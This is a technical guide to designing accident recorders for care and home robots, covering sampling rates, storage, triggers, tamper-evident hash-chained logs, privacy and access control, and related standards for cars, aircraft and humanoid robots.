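A recorder that stored only the time would satisfy this table. It would not reach even level 2 of IEEE 7001's scale for investigators, which requires sensor inputs, commands and outputs. Making most fields optional is understandable, since a robot without a camera cannot record images, but the draft could have required the decision field for every robot that chooses its own actions.

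The decision field holds a four-digit code followed by text. In the draft's example, code 0020 comes with the reason "obstacle detected" and means that the robot is turning left to avoid something on its right. Each manufacturer assigns its own codes, so an investigator also needs the code list for that robot and software version. The field has no place for the options the robot rejected, the beliefs behind its choice or the person who authorised it. A designer could record these in manufacturer-defined fields, but an investigator would then need documentation for each field, which a standard is meant to make unnecessary.

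The draft's examples also contain small mistakes that a programmer could copy. The example of a robot data record omits the robot's clock time, one of the few required entries. It also gives a Wi-Fi strength of 255, although the scale ends at 99. In another example, one record has a time stamp almost 11 seconds earlier than the record before it. In a real log, an investigator might take this for a faulty clock or a sign of tampering.

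Winfield called the document draft 0.1, described it as incomplete and promised further versions. The project also presented an open standard for the recorder to robotics experts and policy makers at a British parliamentary group's roundtable, according to *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. RoboTIPS's list of *publications and useful links* runs to February 2025 and includes no later draft. Oxford Robotics Institute's *EBBHRD*, which applies the ethical black box to dialogue between people and robots, is a separate project. Designers should therefore treat version 0.1 as a useful list of fields and decide the rest themselves.

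### How often to take a reading

The draft suggests a default of recording motors and short-range sensors once every 2 seconds and camera images once every 10 seconds. Images can be less frequent if the robot moves slowly. The recorder stores irregular events, such as a user's command to halt, when they happen.

These defaults might suit an e-puck, a robot small enough to drive around a desk, but they record too infrequently for a care robot. At 1 metre a second, a robot travels 2 metres between motor records and 10 metres between images. If it can stop in half a second and regain its speed in another half, it could brake for Rose and drive on without any sign of this in its motor data.

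A better starting point is to calculate the interval from the robot's speed and the briefest event that matters. The distance the robot travels between records is its speed multiplied by the interval. Locating a robot moving at 1 metre a second to within 5 centimetres therefore requires a reading every 0.05 seconds, or 20 a second. The interval also has to be shorter than the briefest event. If contact with a person can produce a spike in motor current lasting 20 milliseconds, the recorder needs more than 50 readings a second to be sure of recording it. Alternatively, it could read the current that often but store only the highest value since the previous record. An investigator would then know that a spike had occurred, but not exactly when.

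### The storage budget

The storage that each type of data needs is the size of a record multiplied by the number of records. The draft's example image has 307,200 bytes, and at one image every 10 seconds there are 360 an hour:

307,200 bytes × 360 = 110.6 million bytes, or about 111 MB an hour

The draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for each byte and so doubles the figure to 221 MB an hour. A recorder can avoid this by storing the original image files.

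Motor records are much smaller. Assume 250 bytes for each, which is close to the size of the draft's example for a robot with two wheels and eight infra-red sensors. One record every 2 seconds comes to 1,800 an hour:

250 bytes × 1,800 = 450,000 bytes, or 0.45 MB an hour

At 100 records a second (100 Hz), the same data take 90 MB an hour. The recorder can therefore sample the motors 200 times as often as the draft suggests and still use less space for them than for one image every 10 seconds. Sampling the motors slowly saves almost no space on a robot that also stores images. A larger robot needs bigger records. Pepper has 20 motors, and storing a commanded and a measured position for each would take roughly 720 bytes per record in the draft's format, or 259 MB an hour at 100 Hz.

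The time that a ring buffer covers follows directly:

retention = capacity ÷ data rate

The table applies this to a 32 GB memory card, with 250-byte motor records.

| What the recorder stores | Data rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Motors every 2 s, no images | 0.45 MB an hour | About 8 years |
| Motors every 2 s, an image every 10 s | 111 MB an hour | 12 days |
| The same, with images as hexadecimal text | 222 MB an hour | 6 days |
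| Motors at 100 Hz, an image every 10 s | 201 MB an hour | 6.6 days |
| Motors at 100 Hz, an image every second | 1,196 MB an hour | 27 hours |

The image figures are probably too high. A picture of 640 by 480 pixels with one byte per pixel takes up 307,200 bytes, but a compressed picture of the same scene is usually much smaller. Sound and the record of beliefs and plans need additional storage. The game-playing agents in the debugging study described earlier produced 16 MB a minute when the software stored only inputs and changes to beliefs and goals. At 960 MB an hour, this is almost nine times as much as the images. A care robot that makes one decision a second should need far less, but only a measurement on the real robot can confirm this.

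The buffer has to hold more than the history investigators want, because the robot may keep recording after the accident and overwrite that history. Suppose investigators want the 24 hours before Rose's fall, and the robot might stay switched on in her empty flat for another 72 hours over a long weekend. The buffer then has to hold 96 hours. At 201 MB an hour, that takes 19.3 GB, which fits on the card. With an image every second, it would take 115 GB.

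### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Aircraft recorders continuously record everything on a set list, so they don't have to select what to keep. They can store 17 to 25 hours of data, enough for a whole long flight, and a rugged casing protects it. Winfield and colleagues want the same kind of casing for the ethical black box. A serious crash normally stops an aircraft recorder, which preserves the data from the hours before it. A care robot can keep driving after an accident, so a recorder copied from aviation would lose one of the design's main advantages unless it had a way to stop overwriting earlier data.

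A car's event data recorder saves data only when something triggers it. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, describes how it works:

1. While the car is moving, the recorder keeps the latest few seconds in a temporary buffer, which loses its contents without power.
2. A severe enough impact, or the firing of an airbag, counts as an event.
3. The recorder copies the buffer to permanent memory. Capacitors supply the power for this, since the crash may have cut off the battery.

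Cars built to the older US requirements save 5 seconds of data from before a crash, with two readings a second. The 2024 rule raises this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second for seven items: speed, accelerator, brake, engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering. Twenty seconds is still less than the 30 seconds that Winfield and colleagues gave as the minimum for a car recorder.

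NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the new requirements, which were due to take effect in September 2027. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must now comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. US law does not require cars to have recorders, although NHTSA estimated that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from model year 2021 had one. In Europe, a United Nations regulation made recorders compulsory for new car models in July 2022 and for all new cars two years later.

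The 20 seconds come from a Virginia Tech study whose method would suit robots too. The researchers first checked how often a 5-second record of a real crash was too short. It missed the moment when the driver began to steer in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of crashes in which the car left the road. They then used months of recordings of ordinary driving to find out how long the relevant actions last.

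| Crash type | Duration in the middle case | Duration that covers 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | 12.6 to 15.1 s | 16.0 to 18.6 s |
| Leaving the road | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

The engineering body SAE International objected that the study measured what drivers did, not what investigators need to find a cause. It also pointed out that few of the older cars had recorded steering, and expected the extra seconds to show mostly steady driving. General Motors considered 8 seconds more than enough. NHTSA replied that driver error contributes to most crashes, so an investigator needs to see the driver's actions from the start. The objection about old cars is partly valid, but the second part of the study did not depend on their crash recorders. Intersections account for much of the result, and without them 12.3 seconds would be enough.

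For a care robot, the same reasoning would give very different recording periods for different accidents. A collision in the hall might need 20 seconds of data, but the network connection in Rose's flat had been failing for at least 24 hours.

A recorder needs frequent readings to capture brief events. At two readings a second, it can miss a driver pressing and releasing the brake, and NHTSA considered that rate too slow to show how braking and stability systems had performed. The ethical black box draft suggests an even slower default of one reading every two seconds.

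Speed and steering data don't show whether a person or the software was driving. A separate device, the data storage system for automated driving, records events such as the software taking control or asking the driver to take over. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires one. A group from IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt IEEE 1616.1, a standard for such systems, but the 2026 rule changes only the timetable for event data recorders and the reports that manufacturers have to file. For a robot that a carer can steer by hand, the equivalent is the record of control changes recommended earlier.

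| Recorder | When it saves data | Period covered | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Continuously | 17 to 25 hours | Vary with the measurement |
| US car, older minimum | After a trigger | 5 s before the crash | 2 a second |
| US car, from 2028 in stages | After a trigger | 20 s before the crash | 10 a second |
| Storage system for automated driving | At each change of control or similar event | Depends on capacity | No fixed rate |
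| Ethical black box draft | Continuously | Depends on capacity | Motors every 2 s, images every 10 s |

### Missed triggers

A triggered recorder can sample at a high rate because it keeps only a short period, but it keeps nothing if the trigger doesn't fire. The US regulation sets the trigger for cars at a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two move on together, the car slows by only about 2.4 km/h. Unless something else triggers the recorder, it saves no data about a crash that may have killed the pedestrian. Safety groups and insurers were among those who asked NHTSA for a threshold that would include crashes with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, but the 2024 rule did not add one.

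A robot that copied the car threshold would be even worse off. One metre a second is 3.6 km/h, so a robot moving at that speed could drive straight into a wall without triggering its recorder. Its designer needs triggers that match the harm it could do:

- unexpected contact or a sudden rise in motor current
- an emergency stop, or any intervention by the supervisor
- loss of power, of the network or of an important sensor
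- an alarm from outside the robot, such as a fall bracelet
- a button that a bystander can press

The last two matter because they do not depend on the robot noticing anything. Even so, no list is complete. Rose was not wearing her bracelet, and her neighbour would have pressed the button only after a buffer of a few seconds had overwritten the incident.

More sensitive triggers, however, also save minor events, which could displace the one investigators need. A robot that bumps into chairs ten times a day would save ten events a day. Designers can estimate how many events proposed triggers would save by running them on logs from normal operation, as they can for a supervisor's alerts.

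### Combining both methods

A mixed recorder keeps a continuous log at a moderate rate and saves a short, detailed record around each trigger. This seems the best choice for most robots that work among people, because if the recorder misses a trigger, investigators lose detail but still have the continuous log.

Suppose a designer divides the 32 GB card into 24 GB for the continuous log and 8 GB for detailed records. With motors at 100 Hz and an image every 10 seconds, the continuous log covers about 5 days. The detailed record contains 30 images a second, from 60 seconds before the trigger to 30 seconds after it. It takes up:

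307,200 bytes × 30 × 90 = 829 MB

Adding the motor data brings the total to about 832 MB per event, so the 8 GB can hold nine. Compression would make room for many more.

Until a trigger occurs, the recorder keeps the latest 60 seconds of images, 553 MB in all, in temporary memory. If it can write 20 MB a second to the card, saving them takes about 28 seconds. It needs backup power for at least that long, and longer if it must also record what happens after the power fails. Car manufacturers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Those who petitioned NHTSA for more time cited the larger capacitors needed to save 20 seconds of data after an electrical failure. A robot's designer could instead have the recorder write the detailed images to permanent memory all the time and erase them unless a trigger occurs. This needs less backup power but wears out the memory faster.

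### Stopping the overwriting

The draft standard has no rule for freezing data after an incident. Without one, a ring buffer would eventually overwrite even a perfect record of Rose's fall if the robot kept operating.

When a trigger occurs, it is better to lock the relevant part of the buffer and keep recording in the remaining space than to stop recording. Stopping is simpler, but it would lose everything that followed, including the robot's failure to get help. In the example above, locking the 24 hours before the trigger and the hour after it takes 5 GB. The other 19 GB can hold almost 4 days of new data.

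The designer has to decide in advance which events trigger a detailed record and which trigger a lock. These can differ, since a bump against a chair may justify a detailed record but not 25 hours of protection. Someone who discovers an accident late must be able to lock data that the robot has already stored, and the instructions for doing so should be on the robot, where a neighbour or paramedic can see them. Switching the robot off and on again should not erase or overwrite the log.

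Locks also have to be released eventually, because repeated incidents would otherwise fill the card. But if any carer could release a lock, an important record might be lost by mistake or on purpose. One solution is to let an authorised person release a lock after copying the data and checking the copy. The recorder should alert the operator when free space falls below an agreed minimum. Whether the robot should keep working without a working recorder depends on its task. A robot carrying laundry through an empty corridor might be allowed to finish its trip, but a robot that lifts patients should probably not begin another lift.

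### A configurable robotic black box

Writing a new recorder for every robot takes time, and each version can contain new mistakes. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder that engineers can adapt to different robots. The researchers built it for ROPOD, a European project to develop wheeled robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. The paper cites nothing newer than 2018, so the recorder was probably designed several years before 2022.

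The recorder is a separate small computer with its own power supply. It monitors the robot's data traffic without adding to it, so its connection is closer to truly one-way than the e-puck version's. A robot may use several kinds of traffic at once, and ROPOD's prototype handles messages from ROS, a widely used set of robot software; EtherCAT, an industrial network that can connect motors and their controllers; and Zyre, which passes messages between machines.

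An engineer lists these sources in a configuration file, with the name and type of each variable and the maximum rate at which to record it. For each source, a filter then does the following:

1. It receives a message and can discard it if the value has barely changed.
2. It splits a message with several layers into single values. A robot's pose, for example, becomes three numbers for position and four for orientation.
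3. It attaches a time stamp, using the message's own if there is one and the recorder's clock if not.
4. It saves the values in a database.

Splitting the message takes some computing during recording but makes searching much easier later. To use the recorder on another robot, an engineer changes the configuration file. The engineer has to write a new filter only if the robot has a kind of traffic that the existing filters don't handle.

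Two of these choices can cause problems in a forensic log. If the filter drops unchanged values, the log shows no new entries whether the temperature is steady or the temperature sensor has failed. The recorder should save a value at regular intervals even when nothing has changed. The mixed time stamps can also put events in the wrong order if the clocks disagree. The ethical black box draft handles this better because it stores the robot's time and the recorder's time side by side.

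The prototype is a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with the database on its memory card. Mitrevski and his co-authors suggest a solid-state drive for robots that store camera images. When a robot finishes a mission and returns to its charging station, it copies its data to a central server. This preserves the data from earlier missions if the robot is later destroyed, but data from the current mission exists only on the robot. The paper does not describe a crash-proof casing. Mitrevski and his co-authors had tested the system only in a laboratory set up to resemble the hospital, and still planned longer tests to find out how much storage it needed. The design is a good model for connecting a recorder to a robot, but the paper gives no evidence that the recorder would survive an accident.

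### Recording with ROS 2

Engineers who use ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, can start with its recording tool, rosbag2. The tool subscribes to the messages that programs on the robot publish and stores them with time stamps in files that engineers can play back later. It can compress the data and start a new file when the current one reaches a set size or duration. Its snapshot mode keeps recent messages in temporary memory and writes them to disk on command. With a suitable trigger, this mode can provide the detailed half of a mixed recorder.

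These functions save a lot of programming, but they do not make a complete forensic recorder. The tool cannot store a program's internal beliefs or rejected options unless the programmer has the program publish them as messages. If the tool runs on the robot's main computer, it competes with the control software for processing time and stops when that computer fails. A snapshot still in temporary memory is lost if the power fails. The designer has to add an independent computer, a backup power supply and rules for locking data.

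### Testing the recorder before anyone needs it

In the staged exoskeleton accident of 2024, Winfield and colleagues recorded 12 values once a second. Six came from the muscle sensors and the resulting decisions to move the arms, and six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The exoskeleton sent them over Bluetooth to a laptop, which wrote them to a simple file.

The laptop did not draw power from the exoskeleton, so it kept recording when the researchers disconnected the exoskeleton's power as planned. Every value in the log fell to zero, and the investigators correctly identified a power failure. The paper calls this evidence unambiguous, which is a slight overstatement, because zero can be a genuine torque reading and, depending on the software, a broken Bluetooth connection might also have filled the file with zeros. A recorder should mark missing data separately and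 log the supply voltage and connection status.

A minor fault that day also prevented the recorder from capturing any data from the muscle sensors, although the exoskeleton otherwise worked normally. The investigators later needed these data. They recommended an alarm to tell the wearer if the muscle sensors fail. The recorder also needs an alarm for missing data. Each time the robot starts, the recorder should compare the incoming data with the list in its configuration file and report anything missing to someone who can fix it.

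Before the robot goes into service, its designer can test the recorder against the failures it has to survive by cutting the main power during a recording, unplugging a camera, breaking the network connection, filling the storage and triggering two incidents in quick succession. Someone who did not build the robot should then try to work out from the log alone what happened and when. If that person cannot tell an unplugged camera from an empty room, for example, the designer can still change the recorder.

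## Protecting the log's integrity and people's privacy

A recorder that survives power cuts and full storage is still of little use if someone can change its log without leaving a trace. Designers therefore try to make the log tamper-evident, so that investigators can detect changes even if nobody could prevent them. The log may also contain video and sound from people's homes, so designers have to decide who may see it and when to delete it.

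### Who might interfere with the log

| Who | What they could do | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder | Erase the entries that show the break-in | To avoid identification |
| The operator | Edit or delete the hours around an accident, or refuse to hand them over | To avoid blame for poor maintenance or supervision |
| The manufacturer | Change the log through a software update, or withhold the codes needed to read it | To hide a design fault or protect trade secrets |
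| The robot's own software | Overwrite, duplicate or garble entries | A programming fault |

*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta et al., 2024) describes erasing traces from logs as common practice among attackers. The operator and the manufacturer could tamper with logs more easily, because they already have access. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on software agents, discusses this problem in AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers. Customers can check that nobody has changed their logs, but the check relies on trusting Amazon, so it fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Likewise, if a care company keeps the only copy of its robots' logs, anyone in a dispute with the company has to trust that it hasn't changed them.

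The robot's own software is the easiest of the four to guard against. The recorder should accept new entries from the robot and ignore any command to change or delete old ones.

### Why a checksum is not enough

A checksum is a short number calculated from the contents of a record. If a memory fault later changes the record, recalculating the checksum gives a different number. Winfield's draft standard for the ethical black box requires a checksum in every record, but is inconsistent about its length. The notes specify a 64-bit non-cryptographic function, yet to be chosen, while the tables of fields allow eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits. Even a 32-bit checksum would miss only about one in 4.3 billion random errors.

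A checksum may not reveal a deliberate edit, because the editor can recalculate it. If an operator changes the logged reason for a turn, runs the same public function on the altered record and stores the new result, the record and its checksum will match. Keeping the original checksum elsewhere would help somewhat, but a non-cryptographic function is not designed to stop someone from constructing a different record with the same checksum. Because each checksum covers only its own record, the operator could also delete a whole record and correct the total in the data record.

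The draft defines the ethical black box as a system for "securely recording" data, but sets no requirements for signatures, encryption or access.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 solves part of the problem. SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Replacing the checksum with SHA-256 would not be enough, because the operator could recalculate the hash too. The hashes also have to depend on one another, and someone other than the operator has to hold a copy.

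### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, each hash covers both the current record and the hash of the record before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies the method to software agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, uses this formula for a log of what a robot holds to be true of its surroundings:

hᵢ = SHA256(C(vᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ))

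Here uᵢ is the new information, i is the record's serial number, vᵢ is the version of the record format and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. C encodes all four in one fixed form, so the same data always produces the same hash.

SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a much weaker rule: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the robot's speed in centimetres per second, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 123.

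| Record | Speed | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 31 × 123 + 50 = 3,863 | 863 |
| 2 | 80 | 31 × 863 + 80 = 26,833 | 833 |
| 3 | 20 | 31 × 833 + 20 = 25,843 | 843 |

Suppose the speed limit in Rose's hall is 50, and the operator wants to hide the 80 in record 2.

1. The operator changes 80 to 50 and nothing else. An investigator recalculates the hash of record 2 as 803, but the stored hash is 833.
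2. The operator also replaces the stored 833 with 803. Record 2 now matches, but record 3 gives 31 × 803 + 20 = 24,913, so its hash should be 913. The stored hash is 843.
3. The operator replaces that hash too. The whole chain is now consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of the original 843 can tell that it has changed.

An outside copy of the last hash therefore protects every record before it. It also reveals a shortened log. If the operator deleted record 3, the first two records would still form a valid chain, but the last hash would no longer match the outside copy.

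Under the toy rule, the operator could change record 2, then set the speed in record 3 to 950 and get 843 again. A speed of 950 would look absurd, but a real record has many fields where such an adjustment could be hidden. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find an adjustment that reproduces the original value.

### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature shows who approved a hash. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot sign a rewritten chain, but an operator or manufacturer who controls the key can. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it prevents copying, but software that can send requests to the chip might still get false entries signed.

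Some systems change the key after every entry, using a one-way calculation to derive the new key from the old one, which they then erase. An intruder who steals the current key cannot work out earlier keys and forge older entries, but the method does not protect entries made after the theft. *NovaFabric* credits this method to Schneier and Kelsey. It is useful for a robot that loses its connection, because the recorder cannot send hashes to anyone else while offline.

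The outside party could be an insurer, a regulator or a relative of the person the robot cares for. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute takes about 46 kilobytes a day, which a relative's phone could easily store. The operator could still rewrite any records made since the last hash was sent, so the interval should be short. The recipient also needs the number of records and the time of receipt. A ring buffer overwrites the beginning of the chain, so the investigator starts from a saved hash close to the oldest surviving record.

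A dishonest operator might send one version of the log to the relative and another to the insurer. *NovaFabric* counters this with several independent witnesses, who jointly sign each saved hash before anyone accepts it.

A hash tree lets someone check one record without reading the rest. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. Checking one of 100,000 records requires about 17 other hashes, or 544 bytes. This also helps protect privacy, because an investigator can verify one image without receiving the others. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a system for small networked devices that processes over 130,000 entries a second and needs less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records.

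Li tested the chain described earlier on 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot. The chain detected all 412 corruptions Li introduced and used 1.72 per cent more storage than a plain log. But the first version of the software checked the entire chain before adding each record, so writing 500 records took 52 seconds. A single check of the finished chain took 0.14 seconds. Li suggests checking the chain at intervals or adding records in batches.

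The software also cannot recover if power fails while it is writing the last record. This is a serious gap for a robot, because an accident may cut the power and leave a half-written record that an investigator could mistake for tampering.

### What an intact chain cannot show

An intact chain shows that the records match those the recorder hashed, but an entry may have been false when it was written. If a dirty camera led Rose's robot to log "hall clear" while she was lying there, the chain would still be intact. Encrypting the messages inside the robot would not prevent this error either. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that the security functions of ROS 2 protect messages in transit but do not establish that the data match the robot's physical state.

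The chain also cannot reveal events that the robot never logged. Serial numbers expose a missing record only if the recorder had already assigned it a number. If the software never created an entry for Rose's call for help, the numbering has no gap, and only evidence from outside the robot can show that she called.

An operator can still refuse to hand over a log that has been hashed, and a court may have to order its release. But if a relative holds a signed hash for record 48,210, the operator cannot credibly claim that the robot recorded nothing that day.

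### Blockchain records with language-model explanations

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues used Ethereum, a public blockchain, as the outside party. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers store and update under common rules, which makes it very hard for any one company to rewrite. The researchers combined Ethereum with a language model that answers questions about the log.

1. The recorder saves ROS 2 messages on the robot's position, planned path, laser scans, camera images and navigation decisions. It adds selected messages to a hash chain and sends the hashes to a program on the blockchain. Anyone can ask this program whether it holds a particular hash, but only its owner can add one. The messages themselves stay off the blockchain.
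2. A filter turns the raw messages into short, time-stamped statements. If the points on the planned path move further apart and the laser detects something nearby, for example, it can infer that the robot found an obstacle and chose a new route.
3. Software finds the statements most relevant to a user's question and passes them to Llama 2, a language model that runs on a local computer, so the log does not have to leave the building.

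The team tested the design entirely in simulation, with a wheeled robot in a virtual hospital and a simulated blockchain. The robot had three destinations. On one route it met no obstacles, on another an obstacle forced a detour, and on the third a blocked door also made it cancel its first destination. The team tried six recording methods, including one without any protection, and ran each six times on every route, for a total of 108 runs.

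| Share of messages hashed | Messages lost |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 5%, even for data sent over 300 times a second |
| 1 in 50, or a share that varied with the type of message | Under 10% |
| 1 in 10 | Could exceed 30% for data sent about 100 times a second or more |

Processor use stayed around 30 per cent with every method. But the test computer was a server with six processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, and a robot's own computer may have much less to spare. The simulation also provides little evidence about delays, fees or lost connections on a real blockchain.

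Only the selected messages enter the chain, so Fernández-Becerra and her co-authors overstate what the design does when they conclude that it guarantees data immutability. If the system hashes one message in 100, someone could alter any of the other 99 without changing a hash. The method that varies the rate by message type hashes every message of the rarest types, but only one in ten of the navigation decisions, which the robot logs about three times a second. A safer design would include every message in the chain and send only the latest hash to the blockchain. The recorder could save each message first and leave the hashing to a separate process, so that slow hashing would not cause messages to be lost. The evaluation measured message losses and the load on the computer, but did not test whether the system detected an altered file.

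To test the explanations, the team asked 16 questions six times for each route, which produced 288 answers in total. GPT-4, another language model, compared them with reference answers and judged roughly three-quarters or more correct on each route. Some errors would matter in an investigation. On the route with the blocked door, Llama 2 sometimes failed to recognise that the robot had cancelled or aborted a task. It also struggled to identify the robot's starting position.

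Seventeen people rated 48 of the answers and gave mostly high ratings. However, they disagreed about how useful the inaccurate answers were, and some may not have noticed the mistakes. The paper reports a consistency score of 0.98 for the questionnaire, which means that its five rating scales gave similar results, but this does not show that the answers were accurate.

The blockchain protects the selected messages but not the explanation based on them, so an investigator could receive an authentic log with a wrong explanation. To check the explanation, the investigator needs a link from each answer back to the raw messages. For a single care company, a few independent witnesses would probably provide most of the protection of a blockchain at lower cost.

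### Home robots with remote operators

Some home robots let a remote operator see through their cameras. One example is NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000. According to a Mondaq article by a product liability and privacy lawyer, NEO works on its own about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, an operator in California steers it through a virtual-reality headset and can see into the buyer's home.

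Robots like this can collect video of every room, people's faces and voices, a floor plan and the household's daily routine. Visitors may appear in the log without having agreed to it. But the lawyer expects that someone injured by a robot will need its decision logs, sensor data and AI model version, and that investigators of a privacy complaint will need records of what the robot sent out and when.

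A designer can do much to protect both the log's integrity and people's privacy by storing recordings on the robot and sending out only their hashes. The remote operator sees live images, but the operator's computer does not save them. The robot logs every change of control, who connected, which cameras and microphones were on, and what commands the operator sent. A recording stored only on the robot can be lost to fire or theft, so after an incident the robot should send an encrypted copy of the recordings from the relevant period to an independent custodian.

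Encryption keeps the recordings private if someone steals the robot, but it does not stop anyone from deleting the files. The recorder can encrypt with a public key while the matching private key stays off the robot, so the robot can write to its log but not read it back. A function that answers "Why did you do that?" would then need its own short, readable log.

Reduced images protect privacy even from people who have the key. Shrinking a picture from 640 by 480 pixels to 160 by 120 leaves a sixteenth of the pixels, and a face 40 pixels wide becomes 10 wide. That may be enough to show that somebody is on the floor without showing who. Storing only the label "person lying down" would protect privacy better, but an investigator could no longer check whether the label was right. For robots with a learned controller, replay also requires the exact images. A reasonable compromise is to keep the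 exact images for an hour and the reduced ones for several days, and to lock both if something triggers the recorder. If the camera switches off in the bathroom, the log should record who or what switched it off.

Different people also need different parts of the log.

| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Remote operator | Live images during an agreed session |
| Maintenance engineer | Battery, temperatures, error messages and connection status |
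| Resident or their representative | A readable list of who connected, when, and what they could see or hear |
| Investigator | The full log for the period of the incident |

A designer can enforce the last row by splitting the private key into three shares so that any two can open the log. Rose's representative, the manufacturer and an independent custodian would each hold one. The manufacturer could not view the recordings alone or block an investigation by refusing to cooperate. Two holders could still open the log without the third's consent, so each use of the key needs its own log entry.

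### Deleting recordings and keeping evidence

Deleting a record from a hash chain normally breaks the chain. The recorder should therefore encrypt each image, store it separately and put only its hash in the chain. The image can then be deleted without removing its hash, so every other record remains verifiable. The recorder should also log when an image was deleted, who requested the deletion and which rule allowed it.

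Backups make deletion harder, because a company may have several copies. If the recorder encrypts each day's data with a different key, destroying that day's key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable. If the key is split into three shares, at least two holders have to destroy theirs. A hash of short, unencrypted text can reveal the text, since someone could guess "Rose asked for help", hash it and compare the result. Adding a random number before hashing prevents this, provided that the recorder deletes the number along with the text. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues take a more limited precaution. They start each chain from 32 random bytes, so that similar first messages in different recordings do not produce the same hash.

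An accident changes what the company should delete. Suppose Rose's daughter, upset by the fall, asks it to erase all the recordings. If the company is at fault, it might be glad to agree. The recorder should keep the locked period around the fall and delete the rest. Someone other than the operator should decide when to release the lock, and the reason for keeping the data should be recorded. Otherwise, "under investigation" could become an excuse to keep video of Rose's home indefinitely.

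### China's proposed standard for humanoid robots

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. MIIT's 2 December notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invited comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start work on them. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting will take 18 months, so the ethics standard is unlikely to be ready before mid-2028.

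According to Global Times (2026), the ethics standard would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data such as faces. Companies would have to delete data within set time limits and irreversibly erase everything on a robot before scrapping it. ABC Color reports that they would also have to delete data when the user asks. It also lists a companion standard on "sistemas de registro", which could mean recording or registration systems, so it is unclear whether the package would require a recorder.

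Each robot would also need a unique, tamper-proof identifier. Including it in every hashed record would make it harder to pass off one robot's log as another's, though it would not protect the log's contents. In Winfield's draft, even the robot's serial number is optional. China already has a scheme for such identifiers, and Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* reported in May 2026 that over 28,000 robots from more than 100 companies had them.

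The deletion rules could conflict with accident investigation. Neither Global Times nor ABC Color mentions an exception for evidence. A robot that has just injured someone may be too damaged to repair, and an operator who promptly scrapped it could destroy the log while following the erasure rule. The standard would need to require companies to check a robot for locked recordings and copy them to an independent custodian before erasing it.

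## Serving supervisors and investigators from one logging system

The measures that protect a forensic log make it a poor source for a live display. The recorder accepts data but does not send any out, and opening the log may require two people with separate keys. A supervisor needs many of the same events within seconds. Two entirely separate systems would avoid this problem, but they take more work and can record the same event differently. It usually makes sense to use the same source data for the live display and the forensic log, but process it separately for each.

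### Where the two uses conflict

A shared logging system must give supervisors a fast live view and investigators a complete forensic log. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) calls for logs that are sound, complete, tamper-proof and efficient. Sound logs record only events that happened, and efficient logging does not impair the system's use. Saving a complete record takes time. In the mixed recorder described earlier, saving the detailed images after a trigger took about 28 seconds. If a robot were 10 seconds from hitting Rose, an alert queued behind those images would reach the supervisor after the collision.

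The display and the recorder should also handle late data differently. If the connection breaks for five seconds, the display should skip to the robot's latest position, because an old one could mislead the supervisor. The recorder should store every position from the gap, in order.

A summary that suits the supervisor can leave out what the investigator needs. Kacianka and his co-authors imagine a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase, which someone later finds broken. The robot logs each contact with its bumper. It usually hits a wall every 30 seconds when crossing the room and every 5 seconds when turning, so a contact after 15 seconds suggests that it hit something else. The summary "cleaning, 42 contacts, no faults" would be correct, but it would omit the 15-second interval, which is the only clue.

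Even the full list of contacts could not show whether the robot hit the vase or startled a cat that knocked it over. The robot's position and the force on the bumper would help. Since nobody can list every relevant event in advance, Kacianka and colleagues want engineers to be able to extend the logging after the robot enters service. A protected recorder should log each such change, because it affects what later records contain.

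Wide access to the recorder puts the evidence at risk. In the hospital project ROPOD, Mitrevski and colleagues built a remote interface through which technicians can plot a robot's black-box data, download it in bulk and run tests on the robot. This is useful when a hospital has no technician on site, but after an accident a test would produce new data that could overwrite the old. Technicians should work from a copy, and the interface should block tests while an incident lock is active.

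### A robot that reads its own recorder

Winfield's draft standard for the ethical black box contains this conflict between interaction and passivity. The draft requires that data flow only to the recorder, but it also lists as a benefit that the recorder could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?" According to a footnote, the robot's control system would then have to access the recorder, which would violate the principle of passivity, and the draft offers no solution.

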